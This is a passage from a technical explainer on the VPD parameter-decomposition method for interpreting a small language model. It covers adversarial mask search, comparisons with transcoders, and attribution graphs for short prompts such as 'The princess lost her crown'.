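Bushnaq and colleagues found only one other method with a published figure, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers between 8% and 27% while masking all the decomposed matrices. They call the comparison favourable but warn that it assumes both target models used their training compute about equally well.

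That assumption is doubtful here. The small model was trained on nearly 800 tokens per parameter, a very long run for its size, so the end of its curve is probably flat and the percentages low. Its learning rate also decayed over the full 100,000 steps. A run planned to stop at step 8,000 would have lowered its learning rate sooner and probably reached a better loss by then, which makes the percentages look too high. The sizes of these two opposing effects are unknown.

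### Good scores that prove little

The predicted importances can be tested by using them as masks, which keep the parts predicted to be important and remove everything else. This seems the most natural test, but a good score is weak evidence if the predictor was trained to optimise it, as it was in Christensen and Smith's toy model of induction.

The reason is that the test tries only one mask for each text. The predictor chooses that mask and trains alongside the subcomponents, so together they can learn to produce the right output in a way the target model never would. The predictor can even encode the answer in its choice of mask, as happened with L2X's selector and reader. The 2.99 in the table is informative only because VPD's training never optimised for it.

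The same weakness affects older methods that learn a mask and then ablate with it directly. Bushnaq and colleagues think such masks are very unlikely to hold up under partial or adversarial ablation, but they infer this from the design of the methods and do not test it. DiffMask and GraphMask also learn the masks they ablate with, so their low losses do not show whether those masks would hold up either.

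A comparison with transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers, shows what can happen when a test matches the training too closely. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two sets of transcoders, each covering all four MLP layers. One set read activations from the intact target model, and the other read activations that earlier transcoders had altered. The researchers then tested each set under both conditions.

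| Method | Increase in loss, tested as trained | Increase in loss, tested the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on intact activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD, rounded with a cut-off at 0 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders trained on altered activations had learned to correct one another's errors, which helps only while those errors are present. VPD did not have the lowest loss in either matched test, but its results hardly changed between conditions. The increases in its loss are larger here than the 0.23 for the whole model, which is odd because this test masks only the MLPs. The two evaluations must have differed in some other way.

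### Searching for the worst masks

Random sampling can miss harmful masks if they are rare. For example, the output might break only when ten particular subcomponents all have masks below 0.1 at the same token. If each has an importance of 0 and the masks are sampled independently, the chance of this is one in ten billion. VPD's training run covered 13.1 billion token positions, so random masks would produce this combination about once. Gradient ascent can find it quickly if the damage grows gradually as the masks fall.

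The search uses the same mask formula as SPD, m = g + (1 − g)r, but an optimiser chooses r, called the *source*, instead of drawing it at random. One evaluation goes as follows:

1. Take 128 texts of 512 tokens, compute their importances with the predictor, and hold these fixed.
2. Give every subcomponent one source, and give each matrix's Δ one too, which makes 38,936 sources. The same source applies to a subcomponent throughout the batch.
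3. Build the masks, run the masked model, and measure the KL divergence from the target model's output.
4. Compute the gradient of that divergence with respect to each source, and move the source in the direction that increases the divergence.
5. Set any source that has gone below 0 back to 0, and any that has gone above 1 back to 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

The fifth step, the projection in *projected gradient ascent*, keeps every mask between the predicted importance and 1, so the search never ablates a part of the model more than its predicted importance allows.

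The cancelling pair shows how fast the search can be. The squared error is (m_A − m_B)², and the step size is 1.

| Step | Mask of A | Mask of B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The masks start nearly equal and the error is tiny, but the gradient shows which mask to raise and which to lower. The second step overshoots to 1.8 and −0.7, and the projection sets them to 1 and 0.

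For real models, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the number of steps multiplied by the step size at about 2, so using more steps makes the search finer. They expect deeper models to need more steps.

### Robust for twenty steps

The damage depends on how long the search runs. The last column gives the probability the masked model would assign to a token the original model was certain of, if the divergence at that token equalled the average.

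| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence | Probability remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 0.26 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 0.02 |
| 160 | 25.3 | about 1 in 90 billion |
| 320 | 40.2 | about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁷ |

After 20 steps, the model still writes text that is not entirely nonsensical, which surprised Bushnaq and colleagues. They describe the decomposition as somewhat robust at this point and not at all robust at 160 steps or more.

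A divergence of 25.3 means that the model makes confident errors across much of the text. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, and about 8 if the target model's own probabilities are well calibrated. The paper also reports a divergence of about 67 with all the weight matrices set to zero, which is far worse than this uniform guessing. The target model uses the same embedding matrix to read tokens and to predict them, so with only the embeddings left, it probably repeats the current token with great confidence, which is usually wrong.

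The figures are also lower bounds, because gradient ascent may miss the worst masks. The divergence is much higher at 40 steps than at 20, so the 20-step search stopped well short of the maximum. This makes a result very hard to interpret without its number of steps.

A failure under adversarial masks doesn't show which part of the decomposition caused it. The predictor may have scored a necessary subcomponent 0, or the model may be divided into subcomponents so badly that no small set of them would pass. Only a separate search for better importances, with the subcomponents held fixed, could distinguish these two causes.

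### A persistent adversary for training

Running 20 steps of gradient ascent from scratch at each of VPD's 400,000 training steps would take 8 million ascent steps. VPD instead keeps the sources from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch, which reduces the total to 1.2 million. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this approach to earlier work on adversarial training that amortises the search for harmful inputs. VPD therefore amortises both the importances and the attack on them.

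In training, each subcomponent has a separate source for each combination of the 64 places in the batch and the 512 token positions, about 1.3 billion sources in total. Each source stays with its place in the batch as the texts change, so the source for the fifth place at position 100 is used with a different text at every training step.

Each update moves a source by roughly 0.01, so at three updates per batch, moving it from 0 to 1 takes more than 30 batches, and therefore more than 30 texts. Only masks that do harm on many of these texts will keep moving in the same direction, so the sources should gradually expose flaws that recur across texts.

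Bushnaq and colleagues call this efficient but not principled. The subcomponents and the predictor could trap the persistent sources in a poor local maximum, where the adversarial loss would look low but no longer be effective. They therefore always start new sources when they evaluate.

There is some sign of such a gap. At the last training step, the persistent sources gave a divergence of 0.57, while new sources reached 0.93 in the run's final evaluation. Random masks gave 0.24 both times, so unfamiliar text does not explain the difference. But the training version masks only a random subset of the matrices at each step, which alone would lower its loss.

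### Training without the adversary

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the run without the adversarial loss, keeping the rest of the training configuration the same. Without it, they found permitted masks for which reconstruction was worse than random. They also compared the two decompositions at different values of the source. Adversarial training helped greatly, especially when the sources were small and the masks removed nearly everything predicted to be unimportant.

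Training on random masks alone almost never removes all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Each mask varies between 0 and 1, but the average of ten thousand independent masks is always close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the model is trained with its unimportant subcomponents at about half their combined strength. This probably explains much of the result.

The control run supports adding an adversary, but it is a single run. The two decompositions also differ only in degree, since the one trained with the adversary does worse than uniform guessing too once the search reaches 160 steps.

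### The lookup table

Testing every combination is a demanding standard. Bushnaq and colleagues justify it with the lookup table mentioned earlier, which has one component for each training text and a filler component, always scored 0, that makes the sum equal the original weights. Someone could construct the components for the texts without looking inside the target model, and those components would fail on a new text.

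In the smallest case, a model has a single weight, which multiplies its input by 2. Suppose the training data contain three inputs. The lookup table then has three components, each equal to 2, and a filler equal to −4.

| Masks on the first input | Calculation | Result (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 | 2 |
| Importances as masks | 2 | 2 |
| First and second components | 2 + 2 | 4 |
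| All but the filler | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |

The first two tests give the lookup table a perfect score. Any test that mixes the components exposes it.

The third row also shows why the standard matters for interpretability. Researchers hope to explain a model on one text at a time and then merge the explanations into an account of the whole. Let S₁ be the set of components that explains text x₁, S₂ the set that explains x₂, and f(x | S) the model's output on x when only the components in S are present. Merging works only if

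f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂).

In the lookup table, the merged explanation multiplies both inputs by 4. With a single component equal to 2, both explanations are the same, so merging them changes nothing.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD drifts towards a lookup table when given more subcomponents. They trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the usual number. A method that splits general mechanisms into specialised ones should use the extra subcomponents. In every run, VPD kept about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents alive, meaning active at least once in a million tokens, and its sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. In transcoders, the number of live features grew roughly in line with the number available.

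A second comparison measured how many features had more than one near-copy in a version of the same decomposition eight times as large. The share was 57.0% in per-layer transcoders and 2.7% in VPD. This is good evidence against wholesale splitting in VPD, but it doesn't show that explanations of single texts can be merged. Bushnaq and colleagues say it remains unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for that.

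### Too much robustness

Requiring full robustness would rule out some decompositions that seem good. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and the circuits not in use on a given text still add a little interference to the output. Normally this interference has no consistent direction and stays small, but an adversary free to choose the masks can remove everything that pushes the output one way, so that the remaining interference adds up.

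Suppose 10,000 unused subcomponents each shift a token's logit by 0.001, about half of them up and half down. Random masks change the logit by about 0.06. An adversary that removes only the subcomponents that push down raises it by 5, which multiplies the token's odds by almost 150. The predictor could prevent this only by scoring thousands of subcomponents above 0, even though none of them matters individually and hardly anyone would want to list all 10,000 in an explanation.

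Bushnaq and colleagues address this by using the same sources for the whole batch when they evaluate. On a second text, the interference from each subcomponent points in an unrelated direction, so the masks that shifted the first text's logit by 5 shift the second's by only about 0.07. Masks that do serious damage across a whole batch must therefore rely on some flaw common to many texts.

They also argue that this restriction matches how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter in biology texts, and would do so for every input. This set is very unlikely to line up with the random interference in an unrelated text, and if it did, it would affect only that text, whereas a systematic flaw could spoil the edited model on many topics.

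Interference is a less convincing explanation for the results at 160 and 320 steps because the evaluation's 65,536 token positions share only 38,936 sources. If the interference were independent from one position to the next, no choice of sources could make it much worse than random masks do on average. The large divergences therefore probably come from systematic flaws, or from interference that is similar on many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues seem to accept part of this, since they say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and suspect that a much more robust one is possible.

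Another reason the tests may be too strict is that VPD masks each rank-one subcomponent separately, even when several belong to one mechanism. If the cancelling pair A and B formed a single component with a single mask, they would always cancel and could safely have an importance of 0. With separate masks, the adversary can keep one and remove the other. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes real trouble. Grouping the subcomponents during training instead of afterwards would avoid the problem.

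They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require. They suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically perform, and on which texts. If a harmful mask is extremely unlikely to come up in that work, leaving out the unused circuits makes the explanation much shorter and loses little. They concede that such an explanation is only mostly faithful, because the unused circuits are slightly involved in the output.

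That standard works better for editing, where the researcher chooses the ablation, than for claims that a model contains no mechanism of a certain kind. It also suggests a more useful attack than free gradient ascent. Bushnaq and colleagues propose concentrating the search on sums of the subcomponents that matter for other texts in the batch. Such a search would test whether one text's explanation still works when another's is added to it, as it must if explanations are to merge.

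### Checks beyond the masking tests

In the online discussion of VPD, the reader who worried about circuits in use at most tokens pointed to a problem that masking tests can hardly detect, even with more steps of gradient ascent. If a subcomponent mixes two circuits that the model always needs, its importance is 1 everywhere and its mask never changes. The decomposition could therefore pass every test in this section without separating the two circuits.

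Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with five random seeds and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity between matched subcomponents was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. For transcoders trained in the usual way, the figure for matched features was 0.61 or 0.81, depending on the type. So different VPD runs agree far more than chance, but they do not find the same subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, good results under ablation could support a decomposition without showing that it is the only correct one.

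The post announcing VPD calls parameter decomposition more or less ready for models that people care about. That is more optimistic than the results at 160 steps suggest, at least for anyone who needs the low scores to hold under every ablation.

Other people can test the published decomposition without repeating the training. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, fine-tuned the same model using the same subcomponents as a sanity check. Performance improved immediately when the author switched to a single subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. This is some evidence that the subcomponent does what its label suggests, but it does not replicate the masking tests, which depend on whether thousands of other subcomponents can be safely removed.

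## Optimising importances again for a single prompt

A direct search for importances, with the subcomponents frozen, could show whether the predictor causes the failures under adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues run such a search for a different purpose, which is to explain why the model predicts one particular word. That requires a shorter list of subcomponents than their predictor gives, because the predictor includes everything that affects any output in the text, about 205 subcomponents per position.

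### How the search works

The search applies to one prompt and one chosen token, such as the next word after "lost":

1. Run the trained predictor on the prompt. The subcomponents it scores above 0 at each position become the candidates.
2. Give each candidate an adjustable number, starting at the predictor's raw output.
3. Clamp these numbers between 0 and 1 to get importances, and build masks from them.
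4. Run the masked model and read off p, its probability for the chosen token.
5. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to reduce −log p + βM, where M is the importance minimality penalty and β is its weight.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, usually 2,000 times.

The term −log p is the cross-entropy on the chosen token, and it reaches 0 when the masked model assigns that token probability 1. The exponent in M is 0.3, lower than the 0.4 at which training ends. The subcomponents that remain become the nodes of an *attribution graph*, whose edges are gradient attributions between them.

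The masks in step 3 can equal the importances. The adversarial version splits the weight on the cross-entropy equally between random masks and masks that an adversary has made worse with four steps of gradient ascent.

The search can drop candidates, but it can't restore a subcomponent that the predictor wrongly scored 0. The adversary can also only choose masks for the candidates, and all other subcomponents get random masks. With only one prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues can't make the adversary use the same masks on many texts, so they rely on this restriction to keep it from exploiting interference.

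### "The princess lost her crown"

The target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". It processes text from left to right, so only these three tokens can affect the prediction. The predictor supplies an average of 205 candidates per position, which would give about 600 for this prompt, although such a short prompt may not be typical.

Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the candidates in three ways. The last three columns give the probability of "her" in the masked model.

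| Masks during the search | Subcomponents left | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Random only | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Equal to the importances | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

Under the first two kinds of mask, just six subcomponents predict "her" better than the whole model does. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six raise the probability of "her" but don't suppress the pathways that lead to other words. When the adversary switches those pathways back on, the probability of "her" drops to almost zero.

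For example, suppose a model chooses only between "her" and "his". Components A and B each raise the logit for "her" by 3, and C lowers it by 5. The total is 1, which gives "her" a probability of 0.73.

| Components with importance 1 | Importances as masks | Worst permitted masks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, or 0.95 | 3 − 5 = −2, or 0.12 |
| A and B | 6, or 0.998 | 6 − 5 = 1, or 0.73 |
| A, B and C | 1, or 0.73 | 1, or 0.73 |

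Without an adversary, A is nearly enough, and keeping B adds more to the penalty than it saves in cross-entropy. With an adversary, A alone gives "her" a probability of 0.12, so the search has to keep B. Keeping C doesn't help in either case, because removing it makes "her" more likely. Using cross-entropy on one token therefore changes what counts as important. Under the KL divergence used in training, C would be important because removing it changes the output.

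In this example, the adversarial result should be judged against 0.586 rather than 1.000. The adversary can always leave every candidate's mask at 1, which restores nearly the whole target model, so even a perfect set of importances could not score much above that. The 150 subcomponents score 0.443, which is 0.143 below the target model's 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues take the shortfall as a sign that the graph still misses some of the computation. Part of it could also come from the penalty, which favours a shorter list even at the loss of some probability. The attack also runs for only four steps, and a longer one might lower the score further.

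The adversary accounts for only part of the difference between 150 and 6. The penalty weight β also differed, at 0.09 in the adversarial run and 1 in the run that left six, and a penalty eleven times as strong would probably have shortened the list whichever masks were used.

### Two routes to "her"

In the graph of 150, the two strongest attributions to "her" come from separate routes. One route starts in the first layer's MLP at "princess", where two subcomponents respond to words about women, among other things. The fourth layer's attention carries this information to "lost". The other runs through the third layer's MLP, which detects "lost" as a verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

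Bushnaq and colleagues found direct evidence for the first route. When they removed its last subcomponent from the intact target model, the model's top prediction changed from "her" to "his".

The six subcomponents that remain after the search without an adversary match these two routes almost exactly, four in the first and two in the second. But none of the six belongs to a query or key matrix, so with the importances as masks, the fourth layer would weight "The", "princess" and "lost" equally. In the larger graph, the fourth layer attends to "princess" because it generally attends to the previous token. The six subcomponents therefore seem to reach the right answer partly through a computation that the target model doesn't perform. Random masks partly restore the queries and keys, which may be why "her" gets a higher probability with random masks than with the importances as masks.

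The small set carries over to a similar prompt. When "lady" replaces "princess", the same six subcomponents at the same positions give "her" a probability of 0.895 if the importances are used as masks. The probability falls to 0.275 under random masks.

### "The prince lost his crown"

For the matching prompt about a prince, the target model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The adversarial search left 160 subcomponents, which give "his" a probability of 1.000 with importances as masks, 0.998 with random masks and 0.383 with adversarial masks. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 also appear in the prince graph at the same position. These include the route that starts from the verb. The subcomponents that carry femaleness are absent from the prince graph, as they should be if the graphs describe real parts of the model.

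The overlap of 95 would be easier to interpret if both searches had used the same settings. The prince run used a β of 0.05 and the princess run used 0.09, so some of the subcomponents found only in the prince graph may be there because the penalty for keeping them was lower. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report how much the results of two searches on the same prompt would differ.

Without an adversary, the search again left six subcomponents in two routes, and again they failed under adversarial masks. The four that carry information from "prince" respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts "his" by default unless something contradicts it. To support this, they ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the prince prompt, and the model predicted "his". That is weak evidence, because the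 search had selected those six for producing "his". The earlier ablation is better support, because it removed only one subcomponent from the intact model, which then predicted "his".

### Closing a bracket

The third case is the prompt `<u,v>`, where the target model must predict the closing bracket after "v". A 4,000-step adversarial search left 158 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed some of them from the target model and left everything else intact. These ablations test the removed subcomponents without relying on predicted or optimised importances for the rest.

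| Removed from the target model | Probability of the closing bracket |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| One MLP subcomponent in the fourth layer | 0.158 |
| One MLP subcomponent in the third layer | 0.243 |
| Both of these | 0.046 |
| Second layer's attention-output subcomponents (5) | 0.015 |
| Third layer's attention-output subcomponents (14) | 0.02 |
| Fourth layer's attention-output subcomponents (2 of 3) | 0.498 |

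The two MLP subcomponents have the strongest attributions to the closing bracket. Without them, the model shifts its probability to other symbols such as a closing parenthesis, so it still represents that something is open but no longer which kind of bracket. Removing the third layer's attention outputs has a similar effect, raising the probability of a closing parenthesis from 0.079 to 0.279.

A large drop doesn't always mean that a subcomponent has a specific role. Removing one of the fourth layer's three attention-output subcomponents essentially destroys the prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations, which many later subcomponents depend on. The table leaves it out.

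The second layer's result shows that a pruned model can mislead. Removing the five attention-output subcomponents from the target model cuts the probability from 0.547 to 0.015, but removing them from the pruned model, with the importances as masks, leaves it at about 1.000. Someone who studied only the pruned model would conclude that the second layer's attention is irrelevant. Under adversarial masks, the pruned model's probability falls to 0.021, close to the target model's 0.015.

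Component B behaves in the same way in the small example. Removing it from the full model lowers the probability of "her" from 0.73 to 0.12. If C has already been removed, leaving A and B, removing B only lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.95. Once pruning has removed everything that opposes the answer, the remaining parts support it more strongly than necessary, so each of them looks dispensable.

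For this prompt, a search without an adversary left 14 subcomponents. They predict the bracket when the importances are used as masks, but fail completely under adversarial masks. Here β was 0.1 instead of 0.05, so the masks probably account for more of the difference in size than they do for the princess prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues name 11 of the 14, and none of these is in the second layer, even though ablation shows that the target model depends heavily on that layer's attention.

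### Why 150 is not the amortisation gap

The predictor would keep about 600 subcomponents at the same three positions, compared with the search's 150, but it has more to preserve. It has to preserve the model's full set of probabilities at every position, including what might follow "The" and "The princess", while the search has to preserve only one word at one position. The difference between the two counts therefore shouldn't be read as the predictor's error.

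A fair comparison needs a third number, which Bushnaq and colleagues don't report.

| How the importances were obtained | What they must preserve | Subcomponents at the first three positions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | all outputs | about 600, going by the average |
| Direct search | all outputs | unknown |
| Direct search | "her" after "lost" | 150 |

The difference between the first two rows is the amortisation gap, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the narrower question. If a direct search for all outputs also needed 600 subcomponents, the predictor might be close to optimal, but if it needed 200, the predictor would be keeping about three times as many as necessary.

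The search also used a different penalty weight and exponent from training, a different adversary, and a prompt of six tokens, whereas the predictor had trained on texts of 512 tokens. The search can remove subcomponents that the predictor wrongly kept, but it cannot restore any that the predictor scored 0.

A clean test would keep the training objective and change only the source of the importances:

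1. Take 64 validation texts of 512 tokens, freeze the subcomponents, and record the predictor's importances.
2. Optimise the importances for these texts directly, using the KL divergence at all positions, the same penalty weights and the final exponent of 0.4.
3. Let every importance change, including those the predictor set to 0.
4. Repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result.
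5. Compare the two sets of importances under new random masks and a new adversary, with the same number of steps for both.

Using 64 texts matches the training batch size, which affects the frequency penalty. It also lets the adversary use the same masks on every text, so the test doesn't have to exempt any subcomponents from attack. The search would adjust about 1.3 billion importances.

The last step needs a new adversary because importances optimised against one attack may resist only that attack. The search could also miss the best importances, and the measured difference would then understate the gap. A researcher should report the reconstruction loss and L0 separately, because the same total could come from a shorter list or a more accurate one.

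This experiment would also show what causes the failure at 160 steps of gradient ascent. If the optimised importances survived the attack with a similar L0, the predictor would be the cause. If they survived only by keeping thousands of subcomponents per position, the subcomponents would be the more likely cause. A large gap still wouldn't prove that the optimised importances explain the model better, because of the hindsight bias that De Cao and colleagues warned about.

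### What this means for other circuit-finding methods

Many researchers look for *circuits*, the small parts of a network behind a particular behaviour, by learning a mask over its weights, neurons or attention heads. They then test the circuit by running the model with that mask. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the failure of their own small graphs is likely to recur wherever researchers learn masks without an adversary, as they believe a large part of the literature does. In the post announcing the work, they are more cautious and express "some doubt" about the faithfulness of such circuits.

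The evidence comes from a few short prompts in one small model, and it might not carry over to other methods for several reasons.

The other methods usually learn one mask for a whole set of examples. A search on one prompt can far more easily find a shortcut that happens to work there, as GraphMask's results on coloured edges showed. Six subcomponents for the princess prompt are therefore close to a worst case. Still, even a mask that works on a thousand examples has been tested with only one combination of ablations on each.

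Some methods also replace a removed part's activation with its activation on another prompt, or with its average activation, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues remove the weights. If the replacements come from "The prince lost", everything the two prompts have in common keeps working, including whatever suppresses unrelated words. The circuit then only has to explain why the model predicts "her" and not "his", and a small circuit may support that narrower claim well.

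The choice of objective could also account for part of the failure. Cross-entropy on the correct word rewards a pruned model for being more confident than the target, and so for dropping whatever opposes the answer. Matching the target's probabilities removes this reward. In the small example, A alone gives 0.95 where the target gives 0.73, which would count as an error. But matching probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem if masks can be fractional. A mask of one third on A gives a logit of exactly 1, so A alone reproduces the target, and B and C still look irrelevant.

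Defenders of small circuits can also question the count of 150 subcomponents. With only one prompt to attack, the adversary may exploit interference among the candidates that would never matter in practice, and the search would then keep extra subcomponents just to resist it. Bushnaq and colleagues say that all 150 probably play some role, since the search would otherwise have dropped them, but that role could be only to withstand the attack. Repeating the search on several similar sentences at once, with the adversary using the same masks on all of them, would show how many subcomponents the prediction itself needs.

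A small circuit can be useful without being complete. The six subcomponents captured the two strongest routes in the larger graph, and six are easier to start studying than 150. The result is misleading only if the researcher then claims that the rest of the model doesn't matter.

The bracket case is the strongest evidence against that further claim, because it doesn't depend on an adversary. The circuit of 14 seems to bypass the second layer's attention, yet removing five of that layer's subcomponents from the otherwise intact model nearly eliminates the correct prediction. Researchers who use other methods can easily run the same check by removing groups of components outside their circuit from the full model and testing whether it still shows the behaviour.
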